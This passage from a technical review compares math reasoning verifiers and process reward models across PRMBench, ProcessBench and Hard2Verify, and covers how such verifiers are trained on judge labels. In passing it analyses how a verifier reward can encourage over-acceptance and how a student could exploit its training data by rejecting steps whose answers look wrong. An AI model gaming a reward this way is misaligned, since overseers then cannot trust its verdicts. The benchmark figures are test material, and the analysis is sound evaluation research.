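| Sensitivity | Multi-solution consistency | No error | 96.2 | 99.8 | 100.0 | 99.4 |

Song and colleagues conclude that simplicity is the hardest dimension. This is true for the PRM, but it is true for Gemini only if error-free solutions are included. Including them raises Gemini's sensitivity average from 63.0, which is below its simplicity average of 66.2, to 75.3.

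The human scores may be somewhat inflated, because the three volunteers each covered three subtypes and could have learned what kind of error to expect.

### Whether redundancy is an error

One PRMBench problem is to convert 1,000,000 lire to dollars, given that the same gelato costs 1,200 lire or $1.50. The original solution divides 1.50 by 1,200 and multiplies the result by 1,000,000 to get 1,250. GPT-4o added a step that repeats the division and another that double-checks the multiplication, and both are labeled "wrong". Under ProcessBench's rules, the modified solution has no error, so the correct label would be −1.

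Song and colleagues accept that redundant steps don't affect correctness, but they want verifiers to detect them because they use extra computation and make a solution harder to follow. Those reasons justify measuring redundancy, but not combining it with false statements in one score. Checking a result is also useful, and a reward that counts it as a mistake could discourage it.

Whether redundancy counts as an error affects the ranking. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B flagged only 5.4% of the redundant steps. A critic can be prompted to look for redundancy, but a PRM trained to give one score for correctness cannot. Averaged over the six subtypes of soundness and sensitivity that contain errors, the PRM scores 71.2, ahead of DeepSeek-R1 at 69.5, o1-mini at 69.2 and Gemini at 68.8. It also ranks first if only redundancy is excluded. The lead is small, and DeepSeek-R1 and o1-mini answered only the 394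 items, but the paper's finding that PRMs trail the leading general models depends on counting redundancy as an error.

Circular reasoning has a stronger claim to be an error. In one item, x² − x − 1 = 0 and the problem asks for x³ − 2x + 1. The rewritten solution assumes that the value is 2, substitutes x + 1 for x², and declares the assumption confirmed. This is a real flaw, even though the same substitution gives a valid proof without the assumption:

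x³ − 2x + 1 = x(x + 1) − 2x + 1 = x² − x + 1 = 2

Li, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Socratic-PRMBench*, also found redundancy difficult for both PRMs and critics. OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini scored 75.7 overall but 53.0 on solutions that gather irrelevant information. Li, Yu and colleagues suggest that redundant steps look too normal for the models to detect. The models may also detect these steps but not classify them as errors.

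### Other ways of sorting errors

Socratic-PRMBench sorts errors by what the step is doing: restating the problem, splitting it up, gathering facts, deducing, checking, or combining results. These six patterns have 20 subtypes, and GPT-4o inserted the errors in all 2,995 items. *Evaluating Mathematical Reasoning of Large Language Models* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduces EIC-Math, a set of 1,800 solutions to word problems. GPT-4 inserted one error of a chosen type into each solution. The nine types include wrong units, miscounting and missing steps.

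Other schemes start from natural errors. Ai, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *ProJudge*, had six annotators label 50,118 steps using seven types of error. The steps came from mathematics and science solutions, most of them from ten models. Yoshida, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Improving Mathematical Reasoning Capabilities in Large Language Models*, read 583 wrong answers that Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct gave to MATH problems and defined 21 classes of error.

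*Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (Banerjee and Bhattacharjee, 2026) draws on mathematicians' comments on AI attempts at ten research questions to describe four failures: inventing a citation, asserting an unproved premise as if it were background knowledge ("premise smuggling"), solving an easier problem than the one posed, and making local arguments that don't fit together globally.

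The table applies each scheme's definitions to the step from x² = 3x to x = 3. Some of the entries are debatable.

| Scheme | Kinds | Source of the errors | Likely place for the lost solution x = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProcessBench | 4 | Natural | Completeness or mathematical error |
| PRMBench | 9, one without errors | Inserted by GPT-4o | Missing prerequisite |
| EIC-Math | 9 | Inserted by GPT-4 | Missing step |
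| Socratic-PRMBench | 20 | Inserted by GPT-4o | Incomplete premise |
| ProJudge | 7 | Natural | Symbolic calculation error |
| Yoshida and colleagues | 21 | Natural | Algebraic misoperation |
| Banerjee and Bhattacharjee | 4 | Natural | Premise smuggling |

All seven schemes have a category that covers claims that lack support or ignore a condition. They draw the line between algebraic and logical errors differently, and only PRMBench and Socratic-PRMBench include redundancy. PRMBench has no separate category for miscalculations, which would probably go under empirical soundness or deception resistance. Detection rates for "calculation errors" are therefore not directly comparable across benchmarks.

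### Wrong calculations and missing arguments

PRMBench's detailed results give the share of flawed steps that each verifier caught.

| Kind of error | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | GPT-4o | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule that doesn't apply here | 77.2% | 80.4% | 58.7% |
| Contradiction between steps | 68.5% | 74.3% | 54.5% |
| False statement in a confident tone | 55.8% | 56.5% | 64.1% |
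| False statement | 55.5% | 55.4% | 50.6% |
| Subtly altered statement | 37.0% | 39.3% | 44.3% |
| Missing condition or premise | 28.0% | 34.7% | 24.1% |
| Sound steps accepted, whole benchmark | 89.0% | 82.9% | 93.8% |

Apart from simplicity, all three verifiers were worst at detecting missing conditions, catching only a quarter to a third of them. People scored about as well on these items as on the others, so the omissions could be detected. In Sun and colleagues' study of spoiled solutions, however, people were close to chance on missing steps.

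QwQ-32B showed a similar pattern on Socratic-PRMBench, scoring 85.2 on invalid conclusions and 74.0 on missing premises. It scored highest, 96.7, on wrong final conclusions drawn from sound intermediate results, and only 60.2 on restatements that changed the problem. The scoring may account for part of the gap between those last two results. Restatement errors begin near the start, so many later steps build on them, and the correct label for those steps is often debatable.

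EIC-Math gave the opposite result in 2024. Averaged over four tasks, GPT-4 detected 68.1% of the calculation errors and 93.5% of the missing steps. Every solution in that dataset is flawed, so a model that always reported an error would have scored 100%, but this can't explain why GPT-4 did so much worse on calculation errors than on any other type. A missing step in a short word problem may be easier to notice than a wrong product, because checking a product requires recomputing it.

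*Right Is Not Enough* (2025) leaves calculation errors out of its verifier's prompt because a program can redo the calculations. Missing arguments are harder to check with a program.

In ProJudge, GPT-4o was right about whether a step was correct 85.1% of the time. The results for each kind of error count only the errors whose type it named correctly, which were 52.9% of reasoning errors, 40.9% of numerical errors and 27.2% of symbolic errors. It may have detected many of the others but labelled them as another type.

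The most recent evidence comes from *AdvancedMathBench* (2026), which classifies the errors that GPT-5.5, at its highest reasoning setting, missed when verifying advanced proofs. Of the 112 invalid proofs it accepted, 51 contained an unjustified leap and 14 an incomplete argument, together 58%. Computational errors accounted for 15 (13%). Intern-S2-Preview-35B accepted 251 invalid proofs, with almost the same proportions of these error types.

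These are shares of the missed errors, so they don't show how likely the model is to catch each kind. Proofs may contain more leaps than miscalculations. But GPT-5.5 also rejected 95 valid proofs, 94 of them because it was too strict. Most of its missed errors and wrong rejections therefore seem to concern how much justification a proof needs.

Some verifiers' prompts sort errors by severity. The grading prompt in *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (2025) separates critical errors, which break the argument, from justification gaps, where the conclusion may be right but the support is incomplete. *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (2025) uses the same division and reports that its verifier rarely misses critical errors. It adds that a minor gap may not be well defined, since another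 reader could see it as a concise argument.

A false premise can also be hard to find when it looks like a routine use of a theorem. Banerjee and Bhattacharjee examined eight proofs by Gemini 2.5 Flash and found an important unproved premise in every one, but confirmed no invented citations. Their detection tool searches for phrases such as "well-known" and uses a language model to check whether the claim needs support. All five of its confirmed flags were right, but it found a problem in only four of the proofs. In the other four, Gemini had applied a theorem or formula outside the conditions where it holds, without using any such phrase. The sample is small, but this kind of mistake is also common in easier mathematics. Misapplying a theorem, usually by ignoring its conditions, was the largest class of error in Yoshida and colleagues' study, with 77 of the 583 wrong answers.

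### Inserted and natural errors

Ai and colleagues argue that errors inserted by GPT models don't reflect the variety of mistakes that models make naturally. Inserted errors are also spread more evenly across kinds. PRMBench has about 750 items for each kind of error, and EIC-Math has exactly 200. In Yoshida and colleagues' natural sample, 230 errors were logical, 185 came from misunderstanding the problem, 135 were in arithmetic or algebra, and only 32 came from poor knowledge of a concept. Averaging over equal groups therefore gives rare kinds too much weight.

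The natural sample is also biased. It includes only solutions with wrong answers, so it leaves out any that skip an argument and still reach the right answer. None of its 21 classes is for missing justification.

The first error also comes later in PRMBench, at step 7.8 on average, whereas natural errors in ProcessBench cluster in the first few steps. Song and colleagues found that PRMs such as Math-Shepherd's did better on later errors, so this difference may raise their scores on PRMBench.

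Inserted errors can also read strangely. One PRMBench item asks for the product

(1 + cos π/8)(1 + cos 3π/8)(1 + cos 5π/8)(1 + cos 7π/8)

The solution correctly reduces the problem to sin²(π/8) · sin²(3π/8), then uses the formula for the sum of two sines. The labels mark steps 8 to 15 as wrong, counting from 1. But the formula in step 9 is true, and steps 10 and 11 apply it correctly, though all three are irrelevant. The first false equation is in step 12, which leads to a value of √2 (about 1.41) for the sum, when the true value is about 1.31. The labels also mark step 14 as wrong, although its remark that the detour doesn't help is correct. The final step includes the claim that "the mistake" did not change the result, which a model is unlikely to write about an error it made unknowingly.

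On this item, a verifier that followed ProcessBench's convention could name step 12 as the first error and lose credit for accepting the four steps before it. But this doesn't explain Gemini's failure, because Gemini accepted step 12 as well.

The two kinds of benchmark also rank verifiers differently. GPT-4o scored higher than Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B on PRMBench (66.8 to 65.5) but lower on ProcessBench (61.9 to 73.5). The benchmarks also differ in their scoring and problems, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of inserting errors. A direct test would give the same verifiers natural and inserted errors of the same kind, in solutions of similar length and difficulty.

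One advantage of inserted errors is that the researchers know what they changed, while annotators of natural solutions can miss errors. *Pessimistic Verification for Open Ended Math Questions* (2025) examined proofs that its verifiers had rejected but that were labeled correct in the dataset. For GPT-5 mini and stronger models, most of these rejections had identified critical errors that the annotators had overlooked.

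## Training process reward models on model judgments

Human step labels are accurate but expensive. Monte Carlo labels are cheaper, but they require a known answer and often place the error at the wrong step. Developers can also ask another language model to judge the steps. Some keep only the verdicts and use them as step labels to train a discriminative PRM. Others keep the whole written check and train a second model to write similar ones, which produces a generative PRM. In both cases, the trained model may learn the judge's mistakes.

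### Labels that two methods agree on

Zhang and colleagues on the Qwen team trained their January 2025 PRMs using both judge labels and Monte Carlo labels. They started with problems whose answers they knew and solutions written by Qwen's math models, then made hard Monte Carlo labels from eight continuations of each step. They also prompted Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a general model rather than a reasoning model, to analyze each solution paragraph by paragraph and stop at the first error. In a step they call consensus filtering, they kept a solution only if both methods put the first error at the same step or neither found one. In a trial on 860,000 solutions, this kept about 40%.

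Agreement is informative because two methods that fail for different reasons rarely make the same mistake. Suppose a flawed solution has eight steps, giving nine possible labels including "no error", and each method picks the correct label 60% of the time and spreads its mistakes evenly over the other eight. Both methods are correct in 36% of cases, and they pick the same wrong label in only 2% (8 × 0.05²). The filter therefore keeps 38% of the flawed solutions, and 95% of those have the correct label.

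Filtering helps less if the two methods share a weakness. If their only mistake is to miss errors, they agree on the wrong label in 16% of cases, and only 69% of the labels kept are correct. Both methods probably miss some of the same flaws, such as a skipped argument that the completer fills in and a lenient judge accepts. The filter also tends to remove solutions that are hard to judge, so the student trains on fewer of them.

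Zhang and colleagues built the PRMs from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct and its 72B counterpart, replacing each model's output layer with two small layers that produce a score. They deleted all steps after the first error and trained the models to classify each remaining step as right or wrong. Hard and soft labels worked equally well on unfiltered data, but hard labels worked much better after filtering cut a set of 3 million solutions to 1.5 million. The team argues that soft labels give many correct steps a target below 1, which makes correct and incorrect steps harder to tell apart.

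Filtering does not fully explain the released PRMs' performance. In the trial on 860,000 solutions, a PRM trained on the filtered set, 40% of the data, did about as well on ProcessBench as one trained on all the judge's labels, which scored 46.5. The released 7B model scored 73.5. The released models drew on the team's larger and more varied pool, with solutions from two generations of Qwen math models. That probably accounts for much of the difference, though Zhang and colleagues do not give the size of the final training set.

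### A reasoning model as the labeller

A better judge can make the second method unnecessary. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning*, trained a PRM on 100,000 solutions labeled only by the reasoning model QwQ-32B. The PRM scored 67.3 on ProcessBench. The Qwen team's PRM trained only on labels from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct scored 46.5, although it started from the same 7B model and was trained on more than eight times as many solutions. The two training sets also contained different problems and solutions, but the 21-point gap suggests that the judge's quality matters a great deal.

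Labelling with reasoning models takes a lot of compute because they write so much, so Duan and colleagues tried to use QwQ-32B only on solutions that would help train their PRM, ActPRM. ActPRM has many scoring layers on top of one shared model, and each layer estimates the probability that a step is right. ActPRM counts as uncertain about a step if the average estimate lies between 0.05 and 0.95, or if the estimates have a standard deviation above 0.005. Duan and colleagues check only the steps up to the first one that ActPRM classifies as wrong. If ActPRM is uncertain about any of them, QwQ-32B labels the solution and ActPRM trains on the result. Otherwise they skip the solution.

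This matched the score of 67.3 with half the labels. Duan and colleagues then applied the method to more than a million further solutions, kept about 60% of them, and reached 75.0. That is 1.5 points above Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, a gap that could be due to chance. The reduction in labelling compute is more certain. They estimate that their labelling took about a billion generated tokens, 6% of the more than 17 billion used for the Qwen PRM.

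### Learning to write checks

A discriminative PRM learns nothing about why a step is wrong. A generative PRM learns from a reference check as well as from a verdict. Zheng and colleagues, in their survey of PRMs, write its training penalty as

penalty = −log p(z | P, s₀, …, sₜ) + λ × (penalty for a wrong verdict)

where z is the text of the reference check, p is the probability that the student gives to that text, and λ sets the weight of the verdict. In practice the verdict is often just the last word of the text, and developers get a score by comparing the probabilities of "yes" and "no".

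Khalifa and colleagues used a simple version of this recipe to build ThinkPRM. They took problems and partial solutions from PRM800K and had QwQ-32B-Preview write up to four checks of each, with a verdict on every step. They kept a check only if all its verdicts matched the human labels, it followed the required format, and it was no longer than 4,096 tokens. They stopped at 1,000 checks, which covered about 8,100 steps; 92% of those steps were correct. Fine-tuning a 14B model on these checks took an hour and a half on one GPU.

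The table shows results on the two olympiad parts of ProcessBench. As in the team's audit of untrained judges, the scores are for a verdict on the whole solution and are not comparable with balanced F1.

| Model | OlympiadBench, untrained | OlympiadBench, trained | Omni-MATH, untrained | Omni-MATH, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 5.0 | 76.3 | 5.4 | 75.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 44.8 | 73.4 | 45.7 | 74.0 |
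| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 72.8 | 87.3 | 67.8 | 85.7 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 50.6 | 73.1 | 55.5 | 73.2 |

The 1.5B model probably learned to go through the steps in order and finish with a verdict, which it had failed to do for half the solutions. A model that small is unlikely to have learned olympiad mathematics from 1,000 checks. For the 14B model, a better prompt accounts for part of the gain. When Khalifa and colleagues asked the untrained model to look for the first wrong step, it scored 77.7 and 76.6, so training added 9 to 10 points.

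The team also trained a discriminative PRM from the same 14B model on all of PRM800K, which has 712,000 step labels. ThinkPRM used about 1% as many labels (8,100, excluding those needed to reject unsuitable checks) and scored up to 8 points higher on ProcessBench. It was also better at choosing solutions outside mathematics, by 8 points on physics questions and 4.5 on programming tasks.

The comparison is probably somewhat unfair to the discriminative PRM. Khalifa and colleagues judged each solution by that model's score for the last step, so a low score in the middle did not count against the solution. The model's training data also contained few steps that follow a mistake, because much of PRM800K stops at the first one. Using the lowest score in the solution would have been more natural.

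Human step labels mattered even in these small numbers. In another experiment, the team kept every check whose final verdict matched whether the answer was right, ignoring the verdicts on the other steps. This left 128,000 checks, compared with 65,000 that matched the human labels on every step. A 1.5B verifier trained on the larger set was clearly worse at guiding a search for solutions to MATH problems than one trained on the smaller set.

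### Checks that run code

In *GenPRM*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained verifiers that write a program to test each step. On the cosine solution, such a verifier could analyze the claim in step 2, write Python to compute cos 28° and cos 152°, and reject the step after getting 0.883 and −0.883.

The training data needed no human step labels. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote solutions to 7,500 MATH problems, and a Qwen math model completed each step 32 to 128 times, with more attempts for harder problems. Zhao and colleagues then compared the success rate after a step with the rate just before it:

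progress = (success rate after the step) / (success rate before the step)

A step counts as right if this ratio is at least 0.8. With the invented counts used earlier for the cosine solution, the success rates after steps 0, 1 and 2 are 1, 0.875 and 0.375. Step 1 passes with a ratio of 0.875, and step 2 fails with a ratio of 0.43. The rule therefore correctly places the error in step 2, whereas ordinary hard labels put it in step 4. The rule is sensitive to noise, though, since one more failed continuation after step 1 would have made it label step 1 wrong as well. On ProcessBench, the verifier trained with a threshold of 0.8 scored 75.2, compared with 72.3 for a threshold of 1 and 73.2 for ordinary hard labels.

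QwQ-32B wrote the checks, including the programs, and the team ran the programs and returned the output to the model. They then applied a consensus filter like the Qwen team's, dropping any solution if the progress labels and a judge's labels disagreed on any step. That removed about 51% of the solutions and left 23,000. The students were DeepSeek-R1-Distill models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters.

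Most of the benefit came from writing out the reasoning. A 7B model trained on the same labels without written checks scored 60.0, while GenPRM-7B scored 75.2 with one check and 80.5 with a vote over eight. Programs added little. With a vote over eight checks, a version trained on reasoning alone scored 78.8, and one trained on programs alone scored 69.6. A program can recompute a product or test an identity with a number, but the written reasoning usually catches such errors anyway, and a program is of little use for detecting a missing justification.

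GenPRM checks one step at a time, so the fairest baseline is an untrained model that does the same. The 2025 study of evaluation-time compute reported scores for this kind of baseline, using two of the models that Zhao and colleagues started from.

| Starting model | Untrained, one check per step | Untrained, vote of eight | GenPRM, one check per step | GenPRM, vote of eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
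| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 64.8 | 73.7 | 75.2 | 80.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 78.6 | 82.8 | 77.6 | 82.6 |

Training raised the 7B model's score by 7 to 10 points but had no measurable effect on the 32B model's. The scores come from two papers that used different prompts, so a difference of a point or two is not meaningful. The larger model apparently already had the skills it could have gained from training on 23,000 checks of MATH solutions.

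### Reinforcement learning on the verdict

Imitation trains a student model to reproduce the judge's text, even where the judge reasoned badly and found the erroneous step by guessing. In reinforcement learning, the student writes its own checks and is rewarded when they lead to the correct verdict.

Wu and colleagues used both methods to train OPV-32B, which they built on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. In each round, the current verifier checked every solution in a large pool several times. Solutions on which its answers varied went to human experts, who marked the first error and explained it. The team sampled new checks from their own verifier and from other strong reasoning models, kept those that named the step the experts had chosen, and fine-tuned on them. After that came reinforcement learning with this reward, where i is the expert label and j the verifier's answer:

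- −1 if the verifier accepts a flawed solution or rejects a sound one
- λ^|j − i| otherwise, with λ between 0 and 1

If λ were 0.5, the verifier would earn a reward of 1 for naming step 2 of the cosine solution, whose label is 2, 0.5 for naming step 3, 0.25 for step 4, and −1 for accepting the solution. ProcessBench credits only the exact step. Wu and colleagues give partial credit for nearby steps because a verifier that rarely finds the exact step would otherwise get too few rewards to learn from.

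The reward has a side effect that is easy to calculate. Suppose the verifier believes a solution is flawed with probability p, and expects to earn d by naming a step if it is. Naming a step pays pd − (1 − p) on average, and accepting pays (1 − p) − p. Naming a step is therefore worthwhile only if

p > 2 / (3 + d)

A verifier that knows exactly where the error would be (d = 1) should report it once p exceeds 50%. One that suspects an error but has little idea where it is (d = 0.25) should wait until p exceeds 62%. The higher threshold mildly encourages verifiers to accept too many solutions when errors are hard to find.

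The experts eventually labelled more than 40,000 solutions. On the team's own test set, the starting model labelled 61.7% of the solutions exactly right, compared with 60.9% for an early version of OPV, 64.4% for a later one, and 71.9% for the final one. The early rounds used fewer labels, so the gain seems to depend on a large amount of expert work, which model judgments are supposed to replace.

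GPRM relies much more on its teacher model. Its developers, Zhang and colleagues, had Qwen3-235B-Instruct insert errors into correct solutions and then analyze each step. When the teacher's verdict disagreed with the known label, they prompted it to correct the verdict and write a new analysis, whereas Khalifa and colleagues had discarded such analyses. Correcting the analyses keeps more training data, but the teacher writes the new one after being told that its first verdict was wrong, so the text may justify the label without showing how to find the error.

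In the second stage, the developers used reinforcement learning on PRM800K steps that the student had misjudged at least some of the time, rewarding it for correct verdicts. This raised the 4B model's ProcessBench score from 72.3 to 74.3. Reinforcement learning without the imitation stage failed to converge. Since GPRM also reads the later steps, the developers had to extend the flawed solutions in PRM800K beyond the first error, and they kept only continuations that reached a wrong answer. A student could exploit this by rejecting steps whenever the final answer looks wrong, but the results give little sign of it. GPRM-4B located 70.1% of the errors in the Omni-MATH part, where a third of the flawed solutions have right answers, and 61.3% in the GSM8K part, where almost none do.

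GPRM-4B started from the instruction-tuned version of Qwen3-4B. Qwen3-4B scored 73.6 in the *LSR-Ben* tests with thinking mode on and no training as a verifier. The two stages of training thus produced a verifier about as good as a prompted reasoning model of the same size.

### What the student inherits

A process reward model can be more accurate than the judge that labeled its training data if the judge's mistakes are random. Suppose the judge wrongly accepts one in five steps with a certain kind of error, in no consistent pattern. The training data then has four correct labels for every wrong one, and the reward model will usually learn to reject such steps. But if the judge always accepts steps that divide by x without checking that x isn't 0, the reward model will tend to accept them too, because no label marks them as wrong.

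The Qwen results include examples of both. All the PRMs in this table were trained on labels from the judge in the first row, whose scores come from a vote of eight.

| Verifier | Errors located, OlympiadBench | Sound solutions accepted, OlympiadBench | Errors located, Omni-MATH | Sound solutions accepted, Omni-MATH | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, the judge | 38.7 | 92.6 | 36.6 | 90.9 | 61.2 |
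| 7B PRM, judge labels only | 24.7 | 97.1 | 22.3 | 95.4 | 46.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, consensus labels | 55.7 | 85.5 | 55.2 | 83.0 | 73.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, consensus labels | 67.9 | 82.0 | 64.8 | 78.8 | 78.3 |

The judge was lenient, and the PRM trained only on its judgments was even more lenient. The PRM accepted more of the error-free solutions and found fewer of the errors, and the same was true on GSM8K and MATH. A stricter threshold might have caught some of the missed errors, but one would expect this pattern if the PRM had copied a systematic weakness from the judge.

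Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, however, scored 12 points above its judge with a tenth of the parameters. It was also better at choosing among eight solutions, where its picks were right 67.6% of the time and the judge's 65.5%. So a judge's accuracy doesn't strictly limit its student's. But the Monte Carlo labels used to train this student added information that the judge lacked, the known answers to hundreds of thousands of problems. The result is good evidence that a student can outperform its judge when the judge's labels are filtered with outside information, and weaker evidence that it can do so without such filtering.

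ThinkPRM-14B also beat QwQ-32B-Preview, which generated its training checks, by a wide margin. However, its starting model already did so before training, and the teacher's wrong checks had been filtered out using human labels. Whether any student has beaten the final QwQ-32B depends on how the teacher is measured. ActPRM scored 75.0, close to the 74.5 that the study of evaluation-time compute reported for a single check by QwQ-32B. GenPRM-32B scored 82.6 with voting. That is well above the 76.8 that the same study reported for QwQ-32B with voting on whole solutions, about equal to the 82.0 QwQ-32B reached with voting on each step separately, and slightly below the 83.7 that Zhao and colleagues list for it. The most cautious reading is that these students match their teacher, with ActPRM using a small fraction of the compute per check.

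A judge may also have biases from its own training. Wu and colleagues found that most open reasoning models accepted too many flawed solutions on their test set. They suggest the cause may be training on problems with checkable answers, which never penalizes bad reasoning that reaches the right answer. A process reward model trained on such a judge's labels would learn the same bias.

In *Good Learners Think Their Thinking*, He, Mu and colleagues (2025) argue that a generative PRM that reasons its way to a verdict must implicitly be able to solve the problem, so it becomes unreliable on hard ones. They propose looking for signs of error in the solution itself. For instance, where a reasoning model writes "wait" or "I made a mistake", a verifier can trace the mistake the model has noticed. This is easier for the verifier, but it can't reveal errors the solver never noticed, which are the ones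 a verifier most needs to find. Wu and colleagues' finding that supplying the reference answer didn't help reasoning models on ProcessBench is in tension with the argument about solving ability, but doesn't refute it, because an answer provides less information than a full solution.

A student's benchmark score can overstate its ability when the same family of models produced its training data and many of the test solutions. Qwen models wrote, completed and judged the solutions used to train the Qwen PRMs, and also wrote two-thirds of the solutions in ProcessBench. Because people labelled ProcessBench, a student can't raise its score there by repeating its judge's mistakes, although it may benefit from having trained on solutions in a similar style.

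A test labelled by a model lacks this protection. *SAPO* (2026) evaluates verifiers on 3,786 grade-school examples in which GPT-4o marked the first wrong step. On the comparable part of ProcessBench, GPT-4o located only 70.0% of the errors. The researchers filtered its labels for reliability, but any wrong label that remains will count a correct verifier as wrong and reward a student model that has learned to make the same mistake as GPT-4o.

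A process reward model could also score higher on a benchmark whose errors were made in a similar way to those in its training data. GPRM-4B, which was trained on errors inserted by a language model, scored 73.9 on PRMBench, whose errors also come from a language model. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, which was trained on natural solutions, scored 68.2 there. On ProcessBench, which contains natural errors, the Qwen model scored higher, with 78.3 against 74.3 for GPRM-4B.

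## Olympiad proofs written by frontier models

The solutions in ProcessBench came from models released in 2024, and most end in a short answer. In 2025 the strongest AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), where contestants write full proofs and graders check every step. *Hard2Verify*, which a team at Salesforce released in October 2025, tests verifiers on such proofs. The best reasoning models outperform the PRMs by a much wider margin on it than on ProcessBench, but several smaller reasoning models do no better than the PRMs.

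### How the benchmark works

The team took 80 problems from recent competitions. Nearly half come from the IMO shortlists of candidate problems, and the rest from the 2025 IMO, national olympiads and the Putnam, an American undergraduate contest. All became public in July 2024 or later, so the models tested in 2025 were unlikely to have memorized the solutions. Three reasoning models, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, each wrote a proof for every problem without tools. The team dropped degenerate outputs and proofs with a few long, dense steps, which left 200 solutions with 1,860 steps in total.

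Fifty-two annotators, 35 of them with a graduate degree in mathematics or a related field, labelled every step with access to the official solutions. A solution took an average of 90 minutes to grade and 63 minutes to review, for a total of about 510 hours across all solutions. Reviewers settled disagreements over three rounds. ProcessBench discarded its disputed solutions, so *Hard2Verify* probably contains more hard cases and more debatable labels.

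Under the labelling rule, a step is wrong if it contains an error or depends on an earlier wrong step, even if its own reasoning is valid. In the cosine solution, the false identity in step 2 would make steps 3 and 4 wrong as well. If a proof omits a whole case, the annotators mark the last step, because there is no text for the missing case. The verifiers' prompt doesn't mention this convention, so a verifier that places the gap at the earlier step where the proof splits into cases gets no credit for locating it.

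Of the 200 solutions, 42 are entirely sound. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote 72 of the solutions, and 4 of those are sound. The 158 flawed solutions contain 780 wrong steps, about five each, so about four-fifths of the wrong steps come after the first error. Verifiers must judge every step as well as identify the first error, and their score for judging steps depends heavily on how well they track an error's effect on later steps.

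### First-error scores

The team tested 29 verifiers, running each reasoning model at its highest effort. The table shows some of the results for identifying the first error, along with the ProcessBench averages given earlier, where available.

| Verifier | Type | Errors located | Sound solutions accepted | Balanced F1 | ProcessBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Reasoning model | 62.7 | 78.6 | 69.7 | – |
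| gpt-oss-120b | Reasoning model | 49.4 | 78.6 | 60.6 | – |
| o3 | Reasoning model | 46.8 | 73.8 | 57.3 | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Reasoning model | 52.5 | 52.4 | 52.5 | – |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Reasoning model | 32.3 | 76.2 | 45.4 | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Reasoning model | 25.9 | 81.0 | 39.3 | – |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | PRM | 28.0 | 55.6 | 37.3 | 78.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | PRM | 25.6 | 44.4 | 32.5 | 73.5 |
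| Qwen3-32B | Reasoning model | 15.8 | 88.1 | 26.8 | 76.5 |
| Universal-PRM-7B | PRM | 24.4 | 27.8 | 26.0 | 77.8 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | PRM | 5.5 | 17.6 | 8.4 | 42.1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | Other critic | 1.3 | 97.6 | 2.5 | 58.0 |

On these proofs, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B scored less than half of what it did on ProcessBench, and Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct located only 2 of the 158 errors. Qwen3-32B's score fell even further than the PRM's, so the drop is not limited to PRMs. The cause is hard to isolate because the problems, the models that wrote the solutions, the solution lengths and the labelling rules all changed at once.

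A badly chosen threshold probably doesn't explain the PRMs' low scores, because the team tuned the thresholds on 100 solutions from *Hard2Verify* itself, whereas Zheng and colleagues had tuned theirs on grade-school problems. The Qwen PRMs' percentages are consistent with a test set of 100 solutions, 18 of them sound, presumably the half not used for tuning. With so few solutions, the 72B PRM's score has a standard error of about 5 points, compared with about 3.5 for GPT-5. GPT-5's lead over the PRM is secure, but the order of gpt-oss-120b and o3 is uncertain.

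The team says that the PRMs did much worse than random guessing, which it puts at 50. That baseline is right for yes-or-no verdicts, where a coin toss gets half of each group right. It is far too high for naming one step among about nine. As on the Omni-MATH part of ProcessBench, a verifier that answers −1 half the time and otherwise picks a step at random would score only about 10. Answering −1 less often helps a little. With n = 9.3 steps, the best a random guesser can do is to answer −1 with probability 1/(1 + √n), which gives

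F1 = 2 / (1 + √n)² ≈ 12%

Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B scored about three times as high as the best random guesser. Of the 29 verifiers, only Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and the two Skywork PRMs scored below 12.

### Accepting flawed proofs and blaming the wrong step

The team attributes low scores mainly to over-acceptance. From the strongest critic to the weakest, the share of wrong steps caught fell towards zero, while the share of right steps accepted rose towards 100%. GPT-5 caught 78.7% of the wrong steps, and Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct caught 10.1%.

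Seed-OSS-36B, an open reasoning model from ByteDance, accepted a faulty step in each of two examples. In one, Gemini 2.5 Pro showed that two expressions are equal at a single point, then matched their coefficients as if they were identical polynomials. This is invalid because polynomials with different coefficients can be equal at a point, as x² and 3x − 2 are at x = 1. In the other, Claude Sonnet 4 left a case out of its analysis.

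Weak critics fail largely because they accept flawed proofs, but that isn't the main problem for the strongest critics. The team also derived first errors from runs in which the model judged every step. Those results distinguish flawed proofs that the model accepted from those where it placed the first error at the wrong step. The first three columns of figures divide up the flawed solutions.

| Verifier | Accepted | Rejected for the wrong step | Right step named | Sound solutions accepted |
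|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 6.3% | 25.9% | 67.7% | 85.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 9.5% | 39.2% | 51.3% | 81.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 20.3% | 28.5% | 51.3% | 88.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 41.1% | 34.8% | 24.1% | 97.6% |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 83.5% | 12.7% | 3.8% | 97.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 22.0% | 50.0% | 28.0% | 55.6% |

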